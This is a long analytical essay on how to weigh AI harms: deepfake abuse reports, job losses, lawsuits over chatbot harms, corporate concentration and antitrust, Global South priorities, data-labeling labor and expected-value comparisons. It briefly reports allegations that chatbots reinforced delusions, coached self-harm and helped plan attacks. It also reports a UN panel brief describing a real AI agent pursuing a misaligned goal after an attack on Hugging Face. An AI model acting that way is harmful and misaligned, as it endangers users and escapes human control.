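The National Center counted about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data for training AI. That is a serious discovery, but the number of reports depended heavily on how Amazon scanned its data, so it doesn't measure how many children were depicted in deepfakes.

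### Jobs

Call centers are a good place to look for job losses because chatbots answer customers' questions fairly well. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell about 4 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to government figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

The industry's turnover is so high that employers still need to fill more than 750,000 vacancies a year. A company with that much turnover can shrink without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer replacements. Applicants who would have been hired then lose out, but no one will record them as people harmed by AI.

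Call center employment in the Philippines complicates the claim that AI is causing job losses. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* puts the country's call center workforce at 2 million in 2025, nearly double the figure for 2016. Most of that period came before modern chatbots, but Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in August that overseas call center employment was still rising fast. Some economists explain this with the nineteenth-century idea that when a service becomes cheaper to provide, demand for it may grow enough to increase the number of workers.

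Some of the American losses may be jobs that moved abroad, some of which would have moved without AI. Contact Center Pipeline dates the start of the decline to 2024, when AI was spreading, but the timing alone can't show how much of the decline AI caused.

Other researchers have looked at whole labor markets, with conflicting results. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The comparison controlled for shocks that hit a whole company, and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded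 technology firms, so the collapse of that industry's pandemic hiring boom does not fully explain it.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had made no significant difference to pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers about their use of chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The data were good enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

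Both studies could be right. The Danish one mainly concerns people who already had jobs in 2023 and 2024, whereas American employers may have been keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners. The countries also differ, and AI could do much less in 2024 than it can now. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start work in exposed occupations, but up to 2025 there was little sign of a general loss of work. Neither study can show how the AI agents of late 2026 are affecting employment.

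### Harm to chatbot users

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, then abused that trust. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claims that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves, and helped some plan violent attacks. Florida filed the first state suit in June, and there are dozens of private suits.

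OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more safeguards, though no system could be perfect. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

These allegations remain unproven, and the eight complaints don't represent independent investigations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their suits, share the same lawyers and used large identical passages. The suits also don't fall entirely on one side of the dispute about priorities. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) refers to an accusation about hacking as well as harm to children.

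Even if every allegation were true, it would be hard to say how common such harm is. If one in a million of AI's billion or more users came to serious harm each year, there would be at least a thousand cases, enough for many lawsuits and news stories, yet the average user's risk would still be tiny. Some of those people would have come to harm without a chatbot, and a chatbot may have talked others out of it. To estimate the net effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use one. Lawsuits can't provide that comparison because they start from the people who were hurt. They can still establish that a company was negligent toward a particular person, which is enough for a court to award compensation.

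### Why incident databases cannot give rates

Several organizations keep lists of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news stories that people submit and editors group into incidents. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) searches the news automatically. Regulators and engineers can use both to learn what kinds of things go wrong and to check whether a particular failure has happened before.

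Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many harms occurred and how many times they could have occurred, and the databases have neither number. Journalists report what is new or shocking, so the tenth case of a school deepfake may get less coverage than the first. An entry can also cover one victim or millions. The pymetrics findings would count as at most one incident, though Black applicants submitted nearly 40,000 applications for the affected jobs. Journalists had nothing to report until Bommasani and colleagues got access to the company's records. The 22,364 AI-related complaints the FBI received would appear as a handful of entries, if at all.

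When the number of reported incidents goes up, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or reporters may be more interested in it. Dividing by the number of users would not solve this, because nobody knows what fraction of incidents reaches the news or whether that fraction is stable. The same problem makes it hard to show that AI is getting safer.

### From past harm to future benefit

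A legislature choosing between problems needs to know how large each will be and how much of it a policy would prevent. Past harm is a weak guide to future harm when the technology changes this fast. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, racial bias reversed direction between a 2023 model and models released about a year later. The FBI's annual reports include only one year of AI figures, so they can't yet show a trend. Projections of fraud or job loss to 2030 depend on assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how quickly people will adopt it, as do forecasts of catastrophe, although fraud forecasters can check their predictions every year.

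The figure of 11,513 additional recommendations for Black applicants assumes that the models' recommendation rates are equal. An actual law might achieve much less. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's law on bias audits has had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. A recommendation also doesn't guarantee a job, since employers still choose whom to interview.

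The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That figure depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have paid, and the FBI both made the guess and ran the operation. If the figure is even roughly right, the campaign did a lot of good, whether or not the scammers were using AI. Some of the best ways to reduce AI-enabled fraud may be ordinary anti-fraud work, which a government could expand without deciding how dangerous AI is.

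## Corporate concentration as the main AI danger

Some critics think the main danger of AI is the power of the companies that own it. They worry less that AI will escape its owners' control than that a few owners will use it to set the terms on which everyone else works, does business and gets information. Counting harms to particular people, such as fraud losses and rejected job applications, does not measure that power.

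The fullest statement of this view is *Artificial Power*, which the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, published in June 2025. AI Now would rather ask whether OpenAI's power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. This puts it at odds with both usual camps. In *A Roadmap for Action*, AI Now complains that the best-known accounts of AI risk concern either technical bias or existential risk, which it says helps explain why few people see how the industry's incentives work against them.

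Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of AI Now and head of the messaging service Signal, said in an interview reported by Malay Mail (2023) that a handful of companies had "arguably more power than many nation states". She had recently told Fast Company that Geoffrey Hinton's warnings distracted from more pressing threats. Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, makes a more conventional economic argument. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Lina Khan on AI and More* (2026), she describes AI as a stack of markets, from chips up to apps, and warns that a monopoly in one layer can be used to distort the others.

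### How a few companies come to dominate

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the developer has sold anything, while answering one more question costs little. If a training run costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover it, but a company with a million customers needs $1,000. The larger company can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* estimates that the combined share of usage held by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from around 85 percent in 2025 to roughly 91 percent in 2026. A combined share doesn't measure competition among the three, which may still be strong.

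Developers also need chips, and by most estimates Nvidia had 85 percent or more of sales of graphics processors for data centers in 2025. That somewhat overstates its hold on AI, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both. But Google and Amazon are also two of the three largest cloud companies, which rent out the computers developers train on. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29 percent in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20 percent and Google's at 13 percent. Khan sees a conflict of interest when a cloud company has also invested in AI models, because it earns more when those models use more computing and so has little reason to want efficient ones.

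There is no comparable market share figure for data, but Google has a clear advantage because it stores people's searches, emails and documents. Khan recalls that companies began changing their terms of service so they could train AI on material customers had already stored with them, and that the FTC warned them this could be illegal.

A developer also has to reach customers. Khan says most people reach AI through products that Microsoft, Apple or Google already own. Google owns Chrome, the most popular browser, and handled almost 90 percent of American searches when the Justice Department sued it. Khan says it has used Chrome and Search to give its own AI a head start.

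Investment links these layers. A cloud company invests in a model developer, which agrees to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 percent. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so a developer can become less dependent on its investor as it grows.

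Some people hope that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, will break this pattern. Khan thinks they can help new companies compete. Whittaker is much more doubtful. She said in a February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute that open models are useful for some purposes but don't challenge the concentration of data, computing and distribution. Khan and Whittaker could both be right, because a start-up that saves the cost of training still has to rent computers and find customers.

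Opponents think the alarm is premature. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors light regulation, argued in *Antitrust and AI* (2025) that competition in chips, cloud computing and models was healthy, citing OpenAI and Anthropic as newcomers that had become leaders. The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast. AI Now replies that the newcomers rose on the money and computers of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Judging by the figures above, the case for concentration is much stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models, where the few leaders keep overtaking one another.

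### Remedies and the competition record

AI Now wants firm legal limits on the most harmful uses of AI and an end to companies evaluating themselves. It has particular confidence in organized labor, because workers can bargain over how their employers use AI. Khan would consider requiring companies that control a bottleneck to serve everyone on equal terms, and she questions whether they should also own businesses that depend on it. Whittaker wants software that outsiders can inspect and that doesn't depend on collecting people's data. A bipartisan bill reintroduced in Congress in June 2026 would limit how Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft favor their own products. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) that the bill would restrict ordinary and useful business practices.

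The best official evidence on the investment deals is an FTC staff report from January 2025. Weber and Levesque (2025) explain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the report examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, some consultation and control rights, and commitments from the AI developers to spend on their clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked.

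The report did not allege any violations of the law. Ferguson and another Republican commissioner voted to publish it but dissented from the section on possible effects on competition. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, they considered a quick study of three partnerships too narrow a basis for speculating about AI's future. This is a fair criticism of the predictions, but it doesn't undermine the findings about the contracts. Six months later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review Biden-era investigations and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, as Mintz's *Does Trump's AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?* (2025) describes.

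Courts have gone further against Google. After Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the Justice Department asked him to order the sale of Chrome, which OpenAI said it would be interested in buying. In September 2025 Mehta refused, but he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. One of his reasons for restraint was that AI companies had become a serious competitive threat to Google. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

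Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships and had concluded by March 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation. That October it gave Google's search business, including its AI summaries, a special status that allows closer regulation, and in January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their work out of those summaries. The European Commission opened investigations in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI and into Meta's restrictions on rival chatbots in WhatsApp. In January 2026 it also began specifying how Google must open Android features and search data to competitors, including AI companies. These measures deal with data and distribution, and would do little about the cost of training or the dependence on Nvidia.

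### Whether catastrophic-risk rules protect large companies

Many people who worry about concentration also suspect that large AI companies support safety rules to keep competitors out. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Fixed compliance costs are one way safety rules could favor large companies. If testing, security and reporting cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends half.

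The venture capital firm a16z (2026) told federal agencies that small companies may abandon lawful activity when rules are unclear, because even an investigation that clears them is expensive. Its point about costs is plausible, though the firm has an interest in the matter because it invests in start-ups, and it was writing about antitrust guidance rather than catastrophic risk.

Lawmakers have tried to prevent the problem by exempting smaller companies. California's frontier-risk law, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. At that level, the hypothetical $10 million cost would be 2 percent of revenue. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model would have no duties under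 the law.

These thresholds answer much of the charge against reporting rules, but other rules could still limit competition. If developers needed a license before training a model, an agency could hold up a newcomer for months while established companies kept selling. A ban on openly releasing powerful models would remove a source of competition, whatever the developer's size. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and technology entrepreneur, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he objects that safety arguments are leaving a handful of companies to decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a shared research program with enough resources to compete with them.

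The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, which would be odd if they had expected it to protect them. But a company might oppose a strict law and later support a mild one to avoid something worse. Khan worries more broadly that the largest companies could use their access to the White House to obtain favorable rules, whether weak or strict.

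### The 2026 lawsuit and the antitrust waiver

The suspicion of capture became a legal dispute in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so the companies could hold certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly said they agreed that day. On September 18, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued the four companies in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

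The plaintiffs argue that the leaders agreed to slower progress than competition would produce, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. They don't dismiss catastrophic risk either, and their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements.

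The case depends heavily on whether there was an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay is weaker evidence of one than a contract would be. Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin safety work. A court could read that as either a plan to coordinate or a promise to act alone.

A formal pause would be much riskier for the companies. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety may not be a defense. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would keep a pause in place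 would also help prove that an agreement existed.

Amodei's request got a hostile reception. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out an exemption because the companies could use it to collude. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". By October, the administration was describing the companies' bid as "moat-digging", in the words of a Law360 headline. President Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would drive the same companies into bankruptcy.

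There is a serious case for some legal protection. Companies that fear a rival will release a model first may all cut back on testing, even though they would all prefer to be careful. More competitors could make this worse. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives a current example. Chinese developers have been training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and the head of the industry's Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter it.

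A bill introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) would protect cooperation between companies on listed dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers, and they would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. The Just Security article was written by supporters of the bill who advised its sponsors, so its claim that companies could hardly abuse the bill deserves some caution.

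Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber, a business group, selected the contributors, so their answers aren't a poll of the profession. One of them pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Guidance can inform companies of what federal agencies intend to do, but it can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, a limitation the Just Security article identified before the September suit.

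Felstead suggests a cleaner solution, in which Congress requires developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger. Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Elected officials, rather than a group of chief executives, would then decide when to stop. He considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

### Concentration as a catastrophe

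Some researchers on catastrophic risk consider an extreme concentration of power a catastrophe in itself. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, a small group that controlled it might seize and hold a country with little help. If their rule became permanent, the catastrophe would be existential.

People might fail to prevent this even if almost everyone wanted to. Rose Hadshar, who studies the problem, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, that people might not understand what was happening in time. Technology could be changing too fast to follow, or those gaining power could deliberately spread confusion. The heads of the leading companies say they are worried too. Amodei said in February 2026 that he was uncomfortable with the concentration of power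 in his industry, and Altman said in August that he feared a few companies or people might end up controlling AI.

People who fear this kind of takeover and people who fear corporate power have reason to support some of the same measures, including outside audits, whistleblower protection and limits on how police and armies use AI. They may disagree about how the industry should be structured. Breaking up the largest companies would reduce the power of each but might intensify the race between them. A single national project would end the domestic race, but it would also put the most powerful AI under one authority, making that authority a target for a would-be dictator.

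They also differ on how much power is too much. AI Now wants to act against a company that uses AI to hold down wages or shut out a competitor, even if the company could never threaten a government. A foundation concerned only with dictatorship might fund research on detecting hidden loyalties in military AI but not a union bargaining over warehouse software.

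## Priorities in the Global South

The companies whose power worries Khan and AI Now are mostly American. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, cites an estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Governments elsewhere therefore have to ask how their people will get access to AI at all, and who will set the terms.

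*Global South* is a loose name for Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. It includes India, which has a large software industry, as well as countries where most people are offline, so there is little reason to expect a single view of AI.

### Access before either kind of risk

The fullest regional statement is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which African governments adopted in July 2024. It describes what AI could do for Africa, naming agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors for adoption, and then explains why this may not happen. Africa had about 15 percent of the world's people in 2023 but 1.8 percent of its large data centers. Power cuts are common, and about 60 percent of Africans did not use the internet. Developers also lack the data to build software that understands speech in many African languages.

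Lack of access to AI is not a present harm in the usual sense, because a clinic that has no AI isn't being damaged by it. But the two problems are related. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. Elsewhere, he said, it can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind.

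The African Union's concerns about AI include job losses, discrimination, surveillance, and disinformation that could disrupt elections and increase violence. It also objects that a handful of companies now hold most of the data on Africans. Critics call this data extraction, because people in poor countries supply the data and foreign companies sell them products built with it.

The strategy does not list extinction among its main risks, but it later asks the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It also warns that military AI could wrongly predict an attack and set off an arms race. That could become a catastrophe, although the strategy doesn't use the word. It defines a safe system mainly as one that keeps out intruders and prevents data leaks, which is narrower than the definition most AI safety researchers would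 give.

### The India summit and the United Nations

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) starts with affordable access to AI and then turns to economic growth. One of its seven main sections covers security and recognizes the importance of voluntary measures led by industry.

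The New Delhi text puts the spread of AI first, so it offers little evidence that the Global South prioritizes present harms. It doesn't mention discrimination, fraud or misinformation. It also doesn't mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control, although the Bletchley Declaration had warned of catastrophic harm. The word "risk" does not appear in it.

The New Delhi declaration is also weak evidence of what the Global South in particular wants. An Indian embassy lists 89 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. A text that so many governments will sign tends to leave out whatever any of them dislikes. However, India chose the summit's themes, which were about development.

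The UN panel gives catastrophic risk much more attention. Eight of its members come from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of its two chairs is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The summary of its July 2026 report covers benefits and unequal access, then present harms such as sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that agreed with users' delusions. The panel then warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It doesn't give a probability or say how many deaths would count as catastrophic. Its members endorsed the report as a broad consensus, so some may disagree with parts of it.

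Ressa's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the extinction statement in 2023. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. The panel then devoted its first special brief to loss of control over AI agents, after the attack on Hugging Face. UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes Bengio as explaining that researchers had long feared the combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and that all three had now occurred in a real system.

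Governments discussed the panel's report in Geneva on July 6 and 7, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' program (2026) had four themes: opportunities, bridging divides in access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Catastrophic risk was not a separate theme, although UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described avoiding such harm as part of the meeting's central question.

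### Whether the extinction framing serves rich countries

Some scholars object to who gets to decide what the worst outcome is. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that people judge which AI disaster would be worst by comparing machines with their own idea of intelligence, which varies between cultures. An answer informed by Ubuntu, an African tradition of thought that stresses community, would differ from the one common among American developers. They see a more realistic worst case as a world where AI rules reflect the interests of rich countries and corporations, and everyone else has to accept other people's account of their rights and needs.

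They call one part of this *hermeneutical injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for what happens when a group's experience is missing from the concepts everyone else uses. For example, if international meetings use "AI safety" to mean control of superintelligence, a delegate whose country is losing its languages to English-speaking chatbots may struggle to get that loss onto the agenda.

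This is a good argument for giving more countries a say, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is a foreign concern. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would be a disaster in any culture, even though people may disagree about what intelligence is. Gwagwa and Mollema don't dismiss such scenarios, but argue that existing inequalities would shape who suffers in any of them.

A more material complaint is that fear of catastrophe might produce rules that leave poor countries paying rich ones for access to the most capable AI. Suppose governments banned the open release of powerful models. A company in California could still train its own, but a start-up in Nairobi that can't afford to do so would lose the chance to download one and adapt it to Swahili. It would have to rent access from the Californian company, which could raise the price or withdraw the service.

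That is a real drawback, and people who propose such a ban should take it into account. But it doesn't show that anyone invented the risk to gain the advantage. Other safety rules wouldn't necessarily have this effect. Incident reporting might even give the start-up's government information it couldn't otherwise get.

### Data labeling

The labor behind AI is one of the clearest cases of people in poor countries bearing the burden of making products sold mainly in rich ones. AI models learn partly from examples that people label by hand. A worker may draw boxes around pedestrians in a photograph, choose the better of two chatbot answers, or read a passage and record what kind of abuse it describes. Companies often send this work to low-wage countries, including Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela.

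In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to help build a filter for toxic text. Sama's workers in Nairobi labeled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered its other costs, and gave a somewhat higher range for pay. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, so the pay was low but not unusual for the city. The content was a larger problem than the pay. Workers told Perrigo that it had left them mentally scarred and that the counseling was inadequate.

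Freelancers often have less protection than Sama's employees did. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for work they had finished. The newspaper found that many earned far less than the local minimum wage, which was $6 to $10 a day. Interviews like these can establish that abuses happened, but not how common they are among the millions of people who do such work worldwide.

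Content moderators, whose job is closely related, have won the most important court victory so far. Moderators in Nairobi who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over their working conditions and dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal disagreed and let the cases proceed. The court did not decide whether Meta had wronged anyone, but its ruling means that foreign technology companies can't assume that hiring through a contractor will keep them out of Kenyan courts.

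Workers have also organized. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union for African content moderators, and Kenyan data labelers later founded their own association. Their bargaining power is limited because companies can easily move the work elsewhere. In March 2024 Remotasks withdrew from Kenya, and people who depended on it lost their income almost overnight. Many labelers want the work to stay, with better pay and proper psychological care.

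The OpenAI project was meant to make a chatbot safer, which makes it harder to contrast safety with present harms. Stronger filters against bioweapons or abuse may require more people to read disturbing text. A company can reduce catastrophic risk and still owe those people decent conditions. Paying them better would take a tiny share of what it spends on computing.

### News coverage and opinion surveys

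Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, compared how news outlets in 27 countries covered the dangers of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. About half the articles mentioned societal risks, such as job loss and political deception, and a third mentioned legal risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks.

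African outlets gave the most attention to societal risks, at 55.6 percent of articles, and the least to existential ones. But societal risks received the most coverage in every region. Existential risks appeared in 9 percent of articles in both Europe and the Middle East and in 6.7 percent in North America, so coverage doesn't differ consistently between rich and poor countries.

Small regional differences deserve little weight. The study covered only free English-language articles, none from Latin America. The researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting of 1,060 effects and found about 15 percent in plainly wrong categories. The existential category also leaves out some catastrophic risks, because the researchers put chatbots that help people build biological weapons under "content safety", together with hate speech and pornography. The articles also predate the AI incidents of 2026.

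Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This fits the emphasis on access in New Delhi. However, excitement about AI doesn't show which risks someone would address first, since a person can look forward to a better job and still fear a pandemic.

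Ipsos conducts its international surveys mostly online, and it cautions that its samples in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The bias could be large. Suppose 40 percent of a country's adults are online and 70 percent of those are excited about AI. The national figure could then be anywhere from 28 percent, if nobody offline is excited, to 88 percent, if everybody offline is. Weighting the answers by age and sex would not solve this, because a farmer without a phone may think differently from an office worker of the same age and sex. Such surveys are reasonable evidence about connected city dwellers but poor evidence about the people the African Union most wants to reach.

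### The case for a voice in frontier governance

Other researchers from these regions argue that their governments should worry more about catastrophe. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, the Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and several colleagues argue that very capable AI could do disproportionate damage in countries with fewer resources to cope with it, and that those countries need a say in how the world governs it.

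Countries with fewer resources waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines. At the end of 2021, about one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated, compared with roughly two-thirds of people in rich countries. If someone used AI to create a worse virus, the same countries would probably wait longest for vaccines again, even if nobody in them had built or used the AI model.

In remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Guterres told governments not to wait, because the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say they and their people will have. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

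Taking part requires money and trained staff, however. The African Union points out that most meetings on AI take place in rich countries, that travel is expensive and that few African officials have the technical training to follow the discussions. If a ministry has three AI specialists and sends one to a summit on superintelligence, only two are left to deal with fraud at home. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, can't assess frontier models themselves, so attending may not give them much influence.

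The African Union's 55 members would benefit from pooling expertise, since one shared testing center would cost far less than 55 national ones. The strategy already proposes a center of excellence on AI safety and security, which would cover digital threats, political systems and critical infrastructure. Staff who could test whether an AI agent can break into a power grid would also have many of the skills needed to study loss of control.

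## Expected-value comparisons of the two kinds of spending

A ministry with three AI specialists, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to decide where the next dollar or hour of work will do the most good. The usual method is to compare *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This method can't settle what a government owes to people it has already wronged, but it can help divide the rest of the budget. It also shows that the argument for putting present harms first because extinction is unlikely is incomplete, since it leaves out how bad extinction would be.

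### The formula and an example

For a program against present harms, you divide the harm it prevents by its cost. For a program against catastrophe, the equivalent is:

expected harm averted per dollar = (reduction in probability × size of the loss) ÷ cost

The expected-value formula uses the reduction in probability, not the probability itself. Spending money on a 10 percent risk that nobody can change achieves nothing, while a cheap safeguard that halved a 0.1 percent risk would be good value for money.

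Every number in this example is made up except the world's population. Suppose $100 million spent on present harms saves 1,000 lives. Extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive (future generations are left out for now). The same $100 million spent on extinction risk would also save 1,000 lives in expectation if it cut the probability of extinction by 1,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 8 million. If the risk started at 0.1 percent, the program would have to reduce it by 0.012 percent of its value, to about 0.09999 percent.

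The table shows what happens to this break-even point under other assumptions.

| Lives $100 million saves from present harms | Deaths in the catastrophe | Initial probability | Cut needed to match | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.2 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 8.2 million | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | 8.2 billion | 3% | 1 in 8.2 million | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 8.2 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 8.2 million | 12% |
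| 20,000 | 8.2 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 410,000 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 820 million | 1% | 1 in 820,000 | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 21.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.47% |

When only the initial probability of extinction changes, the necessary cut stays at 1 in 8.2 million. But the lower the initial probability, the larger the share of the risk that $100 million would have to remove, and removing 12 percent of a risk for that price sounds much harder than removing 0.012 percent. If the chance of extinction were below 1 in 8.2 million, even eliminating it would save fewer than 1,000 lives in expectation. A critic could therefore in principle win this comparison on probability alone, but only with an estimate about 30,000 times lower than the 0.38 percent that the median forecasting specialist gave in the 2022 tournament.

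At any higher probability, the argument also needs the premise that the money can't reduce the risk by as much as 1 in 8 million. That may well be true. Perhaps nobody knows what to do about superintelligence, or perhaps people would notice the danger and stop it without any extra funding. But someone who has only argued that extinction is unlikely hasn't defended these claims about what research and policy can achieve.

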